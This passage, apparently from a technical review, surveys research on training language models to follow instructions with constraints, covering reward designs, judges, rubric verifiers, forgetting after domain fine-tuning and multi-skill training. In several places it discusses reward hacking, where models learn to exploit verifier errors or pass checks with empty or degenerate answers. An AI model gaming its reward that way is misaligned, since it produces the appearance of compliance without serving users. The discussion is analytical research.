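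Their dataset has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints, more than three quarters of them judged. To avoid unrealistic combinations, they started from existing responses. A language model wrote constraints that each response already satisfied, and a script set length limits based on the response's length. If the constraints are accurate, every prompt has at least one proper answer that meets them.

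The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B was trained with different parts of the reward removed. Multi-IF, one of the tests, extends IFEval to conversations in several languages.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Judge only, for judged constraints | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
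| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |

Removing the judge lowered all three scores and left CFBench, the checklist test in Chinese, below its score before training. Removing the programs lowered IFEval by eight points but did not lower CFBench. Training with programs alone left most of the constraints in the prompts unchecked, so its results probably understate how well programs would work with data designed for them.

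The full reward also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas constraint-only training had sharply lowered the DPO version's score. But this model, the SFT version, had much more room to improve than the DPO version. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. The score of a second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. These results show that a reward for constraints doesn't have to damage ordinary answers. They don't show that the judge caused the improvement, because the programs-only run has no AlpacaEval 2 score.

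The judge, QwQ-32B, occupied eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to grade each batch of 512 responses, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ's verdicts. It needed one GPU and 120 seconds per batch, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval and 70 on CFBench. A judge's ability to reason seems to matter more than its size. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is larger than QwQ but doesn't reason at length, and the model trained with it as the judge scored only 76.9 on IFEval. The judge has to assess all the constraints it is responsible for in a prompt in one pass, which is hard without working through them.

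### Rubrics as the reward

A rubric can cover the requested content as well as the constraints. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, extracted a checklist from each instruction and rewarded responses by how well they satisfied its items. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, built a larger system, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), and used it to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

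Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so RIFL trains a model on a small set of expert rubrics and has it write the rest. A second model, the rubric verifier, decides whether a response meets each criterion. He et al. fine-tuned the verifier on human verdicts because prompting an existing model worked less well. They also add criteria of their own to the reward as a further safeguard against reward hacking, and they keep a KL penalty.

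RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points. Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's annotators, points out that the test closely matches RIFL's training data, which included about 14,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Surge reports a gain of 8.4 points on the same test from only 1,000 expert-written examples of a different kind. But Surge sells such data and used a different starting model, so its result is weak evidence that expert rubrics are better.

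The fine-tuned verifier is still far from perfect. Surge AI reports that its agreement with people had an F1 score of 0.728, 41% better than a prompted model's. LIFT-Bench's judge had a similar score of 0.73 on different data, and it accepted more than half of the bad responses. A model in training can learn to exploit such errors.

Some problems would remain even with a better verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and used three frontier models from different developers to judge the results. They distinguish verifier errors, such as crediting a criterion that the response fails, from gaps in the rubric. Even strong verifiers sometimes preferred responses that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

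### Content constraints inside the reward

*LIFT* puts the content requirements in the same list as the other constraints. Its training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 document-drafting tasks, and the reward is the score that LIFT-Bench uses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on these tasks and compared it with the run on IFTrain, whose answers had shrunk to a few words. The last two columns show the change in points:

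| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

LIFT-Train's gain of almost 40 points on its own benchmark, LIFT-Bench, barely carried over to other tests. Three of the four outside scores rose by less than one point, which could be due to chance. Some of the gain on LIFT-Bench may come from learning what the judge accepts, because the same judge scored training and testing.

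The evidence on answer length is stronger. With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer was shorter than 30 words.

The training prompts differ too, and a request for a document with several sections leads to a longer answer than an everyday question. To reduce this difference, the researchers also trained on LIFT's flat tasks, which have no outline and state their constraints much as IFTrain does. The answers still did not collapse, which supports the idea that the content constraints prevented the collapse. The topics still differed, so a cleaner test would add content constraints to IFTrain's own prompts.

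Within document drafting, the training did generalise. Qwen3-32B, trained only on tasks with outlines, improved from 0.604 to 0.805 on flat tasks. Training on a mixture of both kinds raised its score to 0.896. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

### Why training settles on the easy constraints

Constraints also compete with each other. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with up to five constraints and an equal reward for meeting each one. Compliance improved reliably for constraints the model already met fairly often, but barely improved for some of the hardest.

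If none of the sampled responses meets a hard constraint, training has no success to reinforce. The model can also earn more reward by perfecting the easy constraints if every constraint is worth the same. The paper calls the result exploration bias and measures it partly by how much the pass rates of a prompt's constraints vary.

To test whether this imbalance matters, they sampled groups of responses that each met 68% of constraints overall. Groups with more even pass rates had more responses that met every constraint. Arithmetic explains part of this. If three independent constraints each pass 68% of the time, a response meets all three 31% of the time. If their pass rates are instead 90%, 90% and 24%, the average is still 68%, but a response meets all three only 19% of the time.

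The first of their two remedies is a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They found nine types of constraint that the model met less than half the time and collected 100 successful responses for each. If the model failed a prompt in all 32 attempts, they told it to focus on the hard constraint first. Using up to 500 responses per type generally worked less well.

The second remedy pays more for constraints that few responses in the group meet. For each constraint it meets, a response earns

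1 − share of the group that meets it

The reward averages this over all the prompt's constraints, counting unmet ones as zero. It then adds a bonus for meeting pairs of constraints that responses rarely meet together. For each pair that the response meets, the bonus is

1 − responses that meet both / responses that meet the rarer one

The method averages this over the pairs and multiplies it by two. Here is an invented group of ten responses to the photosynthesis prompt:

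| Responses | Constraints met | Equal rewards | Scarcity rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Bullets and word limit | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Bullets | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1 | Keyword count | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | All three | 1.00 | 1.03 |

With equal rewards, the seven typical responses score slightly above the group's average of 0.63, so training reinforces them. With scarcity rewards, they score below the average, which is now 0.20, and the response that meets all three constraints stands out more.

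Both remedies improved IFBench scores, shown here as strict accuracy:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 27.7 |
| Equal rewards | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| SFT on hard constraints, then equal rewards | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| SFT on hard constraints, then scarcity rewards | 44.3 | 48.4 |

Zhang and colleagues used only tests scored by programs, so these gains may have come with worse answers. Scarcity rewards could strengthen the incentive for empty answers. If the one response in the invented group that meets all three constraints is empty, its advantage is 2.0 with equal rewards and 2.9 with scarcity rewards. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell most on the hardest type of constraint, and scarcity rewards are largest for hard constraints. An obvious next experiment would be to combine scarcity rewards with CALIF or a judge.

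### Reusing failed responses

The two usual ways to reward a model for meeting several constraints each have a weakness. If a response is rewarded only when it meets every constraint, a weak model may never be rewarded. If the reward is the share of constraints met, two responses that fail different constraints can get the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which constraints each one failed.

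Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, keep the all-or-nothing reward but reuse some of the failed responses. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), deletes the unmet constraints from the prompt and treats the response as a success for the shorter prompt. The one-mention answer fails the photosynthesis prompt because it uses "chlorophyll" once, but it satisfies the shorter prompt, "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words, as three bullet points." Training on both versions rewards the response under the shorter prompt and penalises it under the original, which differs only in including the missed constraint.

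For each prompt, HiR samples six responses and replays two failures. Early in training it favours responses that the model wrote with more uncertainty, and later it favours those that met more constraints. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent of prompts with every constraint met:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 26.2 | 57.5 | 49.4 | 61.5 |
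| All-or-nothing reward | 76.2 | 31.1 | 60.1 | 49.8 | 62.3 |
| Share of constraints met | 77.3 | 31.6 | 60.8 | 51.2 | 63.4 |
| Replay of random responses | 79.5 | 33.7 | 63.3 | 53.6 | 66.2 |
| HiR | 81.0 | 35.8 | 64.2 | 54.6 | 65.1 |

Across three models and seven tests, HiR beat SFT, DPO and both ordinary rewards in 20 of 21 comparisons. Replaying randomly chosen responses gave at least half HiR's improvement over the share-of-constraints reward on each test in the table, so the selection rule matters less than the replay itself. Scores on three reasoning tests changed by less than three points.

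HiR could also undo the protection that content constraints provide. If a response leaves out a required explanation of where the sugar comes from, HiR may delete that requirement from the prompt and reward the response for its bullet points. Scores rose on InfoBench, whose questions also cover the task, so the harm was probably small. But DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the responses in both training and testing, and Zhang and colleagues did not separately measure how well the responses answered the request.

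### What each remedy gives up and costs

Most of the comparisons below are with a simpler reward in the same study. For RIFL, the comparison is with the starting model.

| Remedy | Gain | Given up or not measured | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model bonus | AlpacaEval 2: 31.6 instead of 21.3 | IFBench: 30 instead of 44.6 | A reward model scores responses |
| CALIF | Quality: 4.59 instead of 2.96 | Constraint satisfaction: 34.64 instead of 44.93 | At most one pass of the starting model per response |
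| VerIF (programs and judge) | CFBench: 72 instead of 59 | Effect of the judge on AlpacaEval 2 not measured | Eight GPUs for the judge; about 80% of training time |
| RIFL | AdvancedIF: +6.7 points | – | Expert rubrics, human verdicts and two more models |
| LIFT-Train | No collapse into short answers | IFBench: 27.8 instead of 43.0 | A judge with 31 billion parameters |
| SFT on hard constraints and scarcity rewards | IFBench: 44.3 instead of 35.1 (Qwen3-1.7B) | Quality not measured | About 900 SFT examples |
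| HiR | IFBench: 35.8 instead of 31.6 (Qwen2.5-7B) | Quality not measured separately | A judge for constraints that programs can't check |

The studies used different models and data, so readers can't use the table to rank the remedies. For a developer who has only verifiable constraints and little computing power, the evidence is strongest for CALIF, though it comes only from models of up to eight billion parameters. When most constraints need a judge, the VerIF experiments suggest using programs to check the constraints they can and a reasoning model to judge the rest.

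CALIF kept 43% of the IFBench gain from constraint-only training, and the reward-model bonus kept 24%. Part of the missing gain was not useful, because responses such as "config" or "No. 0 1 2 3 4," can pass a check without helping the user. The rest may be real skill that these methods failed to teach. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to count only the responses that both pass the checks and answer the request well, but the published results for both methods give a separate average for each goal.

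## Training several skills together or in turn

CALIF and the other remedies balance two goals within one response. Developers also train models on whole skills, such as medicine, coding or mathematics, with examples that may contain no constraints. This training can worsen instruction following even though nothing rewards the model for ignoring the user.

### What fine-tuning on one domain erases

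Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this loss in published models. They took eight models that developers had fine-tuned on maths solutions and eight fine-tuned on coding tasks, and compared each with its parent, the model it started from. These are averages in percent:

| Models | Test | Parent | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
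| Maths | AIME 2024, competition problems | 11.3 | 56.0 |
| Maths | IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.1 | 55.5 |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 |

IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a single score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about four points. Losses of 19 and 30 points, each averaged over eight models, are far too large to be due to chance.

The models seem to lose more of their ability to vary their replies than of their factual knowledge. Tang and colleagues also trained three models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. Given the message "Hello, world!", one of them replied with an amount of carbohydrate. When the prompt described a meal in another language and asked for an answer in that language, the models complied 1.9% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the models they were fine-tuned from. Their estimates for those meals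 were still more accurate than the original models' estimates, so the new skill had carried over to other languages.

Medical training has a similar effect. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on about 534,000 medical questions with answers written by gpt-oss-120b. Four of the models dropped between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, but one of those four, Apertus-70B, improved from 48.4% to 54.6% on a set of five medical tests.

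When Qwen3.8-27B wrote the answers instead, Apertus-70B ended 6.8 points higher on IFEval, which recovered less than two fifths of the drop in its score. Qwen's answers were longer and took 68% more training steps, yet the model forgot less, so forgetting depends on what the model imitates as well as on how long it trains.

### Gentler settings

Some of this forgetting is avoidable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam, and tracked nine older abilities, one of them IFEval. They varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each update. Developers often choose these settings by the score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues compared that rule with one that maximises

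gain on the new task + change in the average of the older abilities

On chemistry, the settings selected by the usual rule gained 36.8 points but lowered scores on older abilities by 8.5 points on average. The setting selected by the combined rule gained 34.6 points and lowered those scores by only 1.4. Each setting was trained three times, and the standard deviation of the 1.4-point loss was 0.3, so the difference between the two losses is well beyond run-to-run noise.

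The bar exam was harder. Both rules led to the same settings, which produced a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to two points, the gain fell to 7.3.

Most of the forgetting was on tests where the model writes a response, such as IFEval, coding and maths. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The loss on IFEval may therefore be larger than the 1.4-point average for chemistry.

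*Retaining by Doing* (2025) instead proposes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT because the model learns from its own responses rather than copying someone else's. Joshi and colleagues repeated that study's worst case for SFT, in which Llama-3.1-8B trained on general-knowledge questions. With other settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain on the new task and lost almost nothing on other tasks. Copying someone else's responses evidently doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, though it may make the choice of settings matter more.

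Testing the older abilities distinguished the harmful training runs from the harmless ones, and three tests were enough to choose the same settings as all nine. Neither the training loss nor the distance the parameters had moved distinguished the runs.

### Letting the parent model write the answer

For a model that has already forgotten, Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training:

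1. The fine-tuned model answers the prompt.
2. The parent model receives the prompt and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.
3. The parent writes the final response.

The maths pairs scored 69.8% on IFEval this way, close to the parents' 71.3%, and 53.8% on AIME, close to the fine-tuned models' 56.0%. The coding pairs did about as well. When the nutrition models received their own answers as context, they still replied in the right language only 1.3% of the time, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the recovery.

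The method requires running two models for every response, and how well it works depends on the parent model. A 7-billion-parameter parent often returned only the final answer to a maths problem, which broke constraints that called for particular words or sections. Parents with 32 billion parameters did this much less often.

### MathIF and training for reasoning

MathIF tests whether models can solve a maths problem and obey constraints in the same response. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built it from 420 problems that range from primary school to competition level. Equal numbers of prompts have one, two and three constraints. The 15 constraints are similar to IFEval's, such as using no capital letters or ending with "Any other questions?" Hard accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint, and soft accuracy gives partial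 credit for meeting some of them. A program also checks the answer to the maths problem, whereas IFEval checks only the constraints.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models. Qwen3-14B did best, with 50.7% hard accuracy and 67.1% soft accuracy. Model size predicted performance poorly: Qwen3-4B (44.0% hard) scored higher than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (41.4%). Adding the constraints made 21 of the 23 models worse at the maths. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, fell from 52.9% to 31.7% correct.

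Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and instruction following trade off against each other. The comparison between models doesn't show this, because the models that were best at maths mostly followed constraints best as well. They also point out that fewer responses succeeded at both goals than at only one, but chance alone would produce that result for weak models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B met the constraints on 17.1% of prompts and solved 31.7% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, it would do both on 5.4% of prompts, only follow the constraints on 11.7%, and only solve the problem on 26.2%.

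#### The controlled runs

Training the same model in different ways is a better test. Fu and colleagues started from four Qwen2.5 models and used about 40,000 maths problems. For SFT, the models imitated 18,000 long solutions by QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning (RL), GRPO rewarded correct answers. A variant added 0.1 to the reward if the response contained the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. These are the hard and soft accuracies on MathIF:

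| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 / 27.26 | 15.95 / 33.13 | 9.28 / 23.33 | 9.76 / 23.53 |
| SFT | 7.86 / 22.70 | 7.86 / 21.03 | 7.86 / 21.03 | 8.09 / 22.06 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.86 / 20.44 | 7.62 / 21.07 | 7.14 / 20.56 | 8.57 / 21.03 |
| RL | 9.52 / 23.97 | 10.48 / 27.26 | 8.33 / 21.31 | 7.85 / 22.62 |
| RL with format reward | 10.95 / 28.49 | 14.52 / 32.50 | 7.62 / 20.08 | 7.86 / 21.79 |

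And these are the average scores on maths benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 13.59 | 18.91 | 20.68 |
| SFT | 4.20 | 23.10 | 14.39 | 29.11 |
| SFT, then RL | 12.54 | 32.82 | 24.71 | 40.65 |
| RL | 14.58 | 28.39 | 24.88 | 32.61 |
| RL with format reward | 11.17 | 24.80 | 23.95 | 32.66 |

Maths scores rose in 15 of the 16 runs, and hard accuracy fell in 15 of the 16. The falls look more consistent than they are, because the four runs on each model share one starting score. If that score was high by chance, all four runs would seem to lower accuracy. With 420 prompts, a score near 10% has a 95% margin of error of about three points, and for three of the four models, no run changed the score by more than that.

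Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. It met every constraint on 67 prompts before training, 33 after SFT and 44 after RL. With the format reward, which is unrelated to the user's constraints, it met every constraint on 61 prompts, but its maths score improved less.

These starting models followed few constraints, so training could not reduce their instruction following by much. The eight maths models that Tang and colleagues collected show the effect of training more clearly, because their parents were already capable assistants. On MathIF, the parents had a hard accuracy of 50.1% and solved 40.6% of the problems. The fine-tuned models had a hard accuracy of 21.3% and solved 65.0%. One fine-tuned model found the right remainder for a polynomial but wrote a capital R in a response that had to be all lowercase. When the parents wrote the final responses with the fine-tuned models' answers as context,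 they had a hard accuracy of 45.8% and solved 64.0%, so a much better combination of the two was possible on the same prompts.

#### Does longer reasoning cause the loss?

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraints. In three models, responses with longer reasoning met fewer constraints. But models also reason longer on harder problems, where they followed constraints less well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

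They then lengthened the reasoning directly by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning. On the school maths problems, soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of these extensions rose from two to eight.

They also continued the same model's reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. A response that ran over the limit earned no reward.

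| Limit in tokens | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Soft accuracy falls with every increase in the limit. Hard accuracy varies by only 20 prompts out of 420, which could be due to chance. Maths scores stop improving at 4,000 tokens, so the longest limit brought no gain in maths to offset the lower accuracy.

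Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, had the largest effect. Qwen3-32B then met every constraint on 249 prompts instead of 184, even though the reasoning had become slightly longer. This suggests that the problem is the distance between the constraint and the answer more than the reasoning itself. But the reminder also reduced correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. The trade-off was worse for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose soft accuracy rose by less than a point while correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

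Senthil Kumar compared the same models with thinking on and off and found average changes on IFEval much smaller than the losses in Tang and colleagues' models. Those losses therefore probably come from what the models learned in training, not just from reasoning before they answer.

### Training a reasoning model on constraints as well

In *Beyond the Trade-off* (August 2025), Ren, He and colleagues trained a reasoning model to follow constraints and found almost no loss in its reasoning ability, which suggests that the two skills are not inherently incompatible.

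Their method starts with 3,000 requests and adds constraints to each one at a time, up to a maximum of five, which gives about 13,600 prompts. Programs check 23 types of constraint. For another 25 types, such as imitating an author's style, a small classifier estimates the probability that the response complies. The reward is the average of these results over the prompt's constraints.

The classifier learns from the model's own answers, so it needs no human labels or stronger model. Suppose one prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and the next asks for the same explanation as a letter. The model's answer to the second prompt becomes an example that meets the letter constraint, and its answer to the first becomes an example that doesn't. These labels will sometimes be wrong, but they agreed closely with people's judgements in a check.

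Ren and colleagues mixed in 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions, rewarded for correct answers, and trained with GRPO:

| Model | | IFEval | FollowBench | ComplexBench | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before | 61.7 | 41.7 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| | After | 71.7 | 49.1 | 60.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-R | Before | 72.3 | 49.4 | 63.3 | 34.9 |
| | After | 83.9 | 52.7 | 66.7 | 35.3 |

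The last column averages six tests of reasoning and knowledge. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average stayed steady, but its scores fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025, and rose slightly on the other four tests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so even the larger fall is less than one problem.

Scores on FollowBench and ComplexBench also rose, which usually did not happen with constraint-only training. The effect on writing quality is less clear. On WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 5.3 to 5.6, but the strongest model in the study, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

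The maths and science problems were presumably included to protect reasoning, but the study has no run without them, so it can't show how much they helped. It does show that a reasoning model can regain some of its instruction following without losing its reasoning ability. This suggests that the losses in the maths-only runs came from leaving constraints out of the training, and were not an unavoidable result of better reasoning.

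### Three skills in one model

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, compared mixed and sequential training directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 prompts each for maths, chat and constraints, using a variant of GRPO. Programs scored the maths and constraint prompts, and a judge model scored chat. The instruction-following score is the average of IFBench and IFEval.

| Training | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
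|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| Maths only | 61.7 | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Chat only | 51.6 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Constraints only | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| Constraints, then chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| Constraints, then chat, then maths | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Constraints, then maths, then chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 35.3 |
| All three mixed | 60.1 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

Maths training alone lowered the instruction-following average by 1.1 points. When the skills were trained in turn, constraint training raised the average by 9.9 points, and the two later stages lowered it by 1.9. Training all three skills together from the start gave an average 0.8 points below the better sequence and 0.6 above the other, so neither arrangement has a clear advantage for instruction following. In the sequences, maths and chat both scored higher when trained last, by two points and nearly three points respectively.

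Chat training on its own raised the instruction-following average by 2.0 points, but chat training after constraint training lowered it by 1.7 points. A model that follows few constraints can improve by training on chat data, but a model that has just been trained on constraints can lose some of that skill.

Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Zhang and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.0 for IFBench and 1.2 for IFEval. If errors on the two tests are independent, the difference between two models' averages has a standard deviation of about 1.1. The 9.9-point gain is far larger than that, but the 1.1-point loss from maths is one standard deviation, the 1.9-point drop is less than two, and the gap between mixing and the better sequence is less than one.

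Even those figures leave out variation between training runs, because they come from sampling four responses to each prompt after a single training run of each method. A separate table in the paper gives the maths-only model 60.4 on maths instead of 61.7, and the chat-only model 43.3 on chat instead of 45.1. These unexplained differences are as large as most of the effects on instruction following.

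Qwen3-4B also started low in this study, scoring 39.4% on IFEval before training, compared with 73.0% in Senthil Kumar's tests with thinking off. Zhang and colleagues probably used the pretrained version, before the developer's own fine-tuning. A model already fine-tuned as an assistant might lose more of its ability to follow instructions, as the models that were further trained on maths did.

Adding chat to the training doesn't remove the incentive for empty answers either, because the chat reward applies only to chat prompts. Constraint training lowered the chat average by only 1.1 points, but the chat tests measure answers to ordinary requests. No judge rated the quality of answers to IFBench prompts, where Yoon and colleagues found large losses in quality.

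### The order of chat and maths

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the order of training more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on chat and maths, without any constraint prompts. The table includes two versions of gradient surgery, their remedy for the problems of mixed training.

| Model | Training | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
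|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen | Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen | Mixed, global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen | Mixed, modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 |
| Llama | Maths, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 21.4 |
| Llama | Chat, then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 |
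| Llama | Mixed, global surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama | Mixed, modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 |

Training Qwen on chat before maths gave slightly better results. Cai and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model with low entropy explores less in the next stage, so they recommend starting with the skill that keeps responses varied.

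Llama's results contradict the recommendation. Its chat score was 31.0 when maths training came first, but maths training after chat training reduced it to −0.1 (one of the chat tests allows negative scores). The best order evidently depends on the model. The order hardly affected instruction following, where scores differed by 0.4 points on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama.

### How gradient surgery works

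When two tasks' gradients conflict, gradient surgery removes the conflicting part before the model takes the step. The modular version works like this:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task in the batch.
2. Divide each gradient into modules, such as the attention block of one layer.
3. In each module, check whether the inner product of two tasks' gradients is negative.
4. If it is, remove from each gradient the part that points against the other.
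5. Add the corrected gradients and update the model.

For gradients g₁ and g₂ that conflict, the correction to g₁ is

corrected g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

with the same formula, reversed, for g₂. Take g₁ = (4, 0) for constraints and g₂ = (−0.5, 1) for quality, the gradients whose plain sum raised constraint scores but lowered quality by 0.0075. Their inner product is −2. The corrected gradients are (3.2, 1.6) and (0, 1), which add up to (3.2, 2.6). A step of the same size, 0.01, now raises constraints by 0.128 and quality by 0.010.

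Global surgery applies the formula once to the whole model, so a strong conflict in one module can change the update everywhere, including in modules where the tasks agree. Agreement in other modules can also hide a conflict, because the inner product for the whole model is the sum of its modules' inner products.

When Cai and colleagues added constraint prompts as a third task on Llama, the average instruction-following score was 25.4 with plain mixing, 31.1 with global surgery and 30.0 with modular surgery. The gains of about five points are probably more than sampling noise, since the two tests have more than 800 prompts in total, but the training may have been run only once. The 1.1-point difference between the two kinds of surgery is too small to interpret. Modular surgery's main advantage was in chat, where it scored 30.5 against 24.2.

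On Qwen, modular surgery raised the chat average by 12.6 points over plain mixing, but most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score went from 26.2 to 59.3. Scores on the other two chat tests rose by 1.2 and 3.5 points.

### How CARE-RL protects earlier stages

CARE-RL is a remedy for sequential training. It treats the change that each stage made to the model as a record of what the model learned, and limits later updates that would reverse it:

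1. After a stage, subtract the old parameters from the new ones.
2. In each layer, find the few directions that account for 95% of that change, measured by its squared size.
3. Combine the directions from all earlier stages into one set at right angles to each other.
4. In later stages, split every proposed update into its parts along these directions and a remainder.
5. Multiply parts that continue an earlier change by 1.2 and parts that reverse one by 0.2. Leave the remainder alone.

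Suppose constraint training moved two parameters in the direction (1, 0), and maths training then produces the update (−3, 2). The −3 would undo the earlier change, so CARE-RL shrinks it and applies (−0.6, 2). If the update were (3, 2), CARE-RL would increase the 3 and apply (3.6, 2).

Zhang and colleagues checked that the saved directions carry the skill. Constraint training had raised the instruction-following average from 28.7 to 38.6. The model scored 37.8 when they kept only the part of the change along the saved directions, and 30.1 when they removed that part. Keeping an equal number of random directions gave 30.5.

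The full method also changes the chat reward. A judge model first decides whether a prompt suits a rubric or an overall assessment, writes the criteria, and then grades every response to that prompt by the same criteria. These are the results of the constraints–chat–maths sequence with each part added:

| Method | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
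| Protected updates | 63.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| New chat reward | 62.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Both (CARE-RL) | 62.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Protecting the updates added 0.8 points to instruction following with the old chat reward and 1.1 with the new one. Both gains are within the noise, and the full method's 1.4-point gain is only slightly more than one standard deviation. The 4.8-point gain in chat is more convincing, and the new reward seems to account for more of it than the protection does.

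Zhang and colleagues report similar gains on Qwen2.5-7B, but several of their baseline scores match scores from Cai and colleagues to the decimal, under different test names and for a different order of training. For example, Cai and colleagues' maths-then-chat run scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.9 on creative writing. In *CARE-RL*, a sequence that ends with maths scored 35.4 on creative writing and 43.9 on ResearchQA. Until someone explains the match, the Qwen2.5-7B comparison is weak support for the method. Cai and colleagues did not test Qwen3-4B, so this doubt doesn't apply to the results above, but those still rest on one training run per method.

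## What developers' reports and released models show

The CARE-RL experiments trained one small model on three skills. Developers train their released models on more skills, and these models are usually larger. Some developers publish scores after every training stage, which can show whether a gain in instruction following survives several later stages of unrelated training. Few small experiments test this.

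Developers' reports and released models rarely show what caused a change. A new training stage brings new prompts, a new reward and often a new limit on response length together. The developer usually runs the full pipeline once, picks the checkpoint to carry forward, and doesn't train a second copy without the new stage for comparison.

### Nemotron-Cascade, stage by stage

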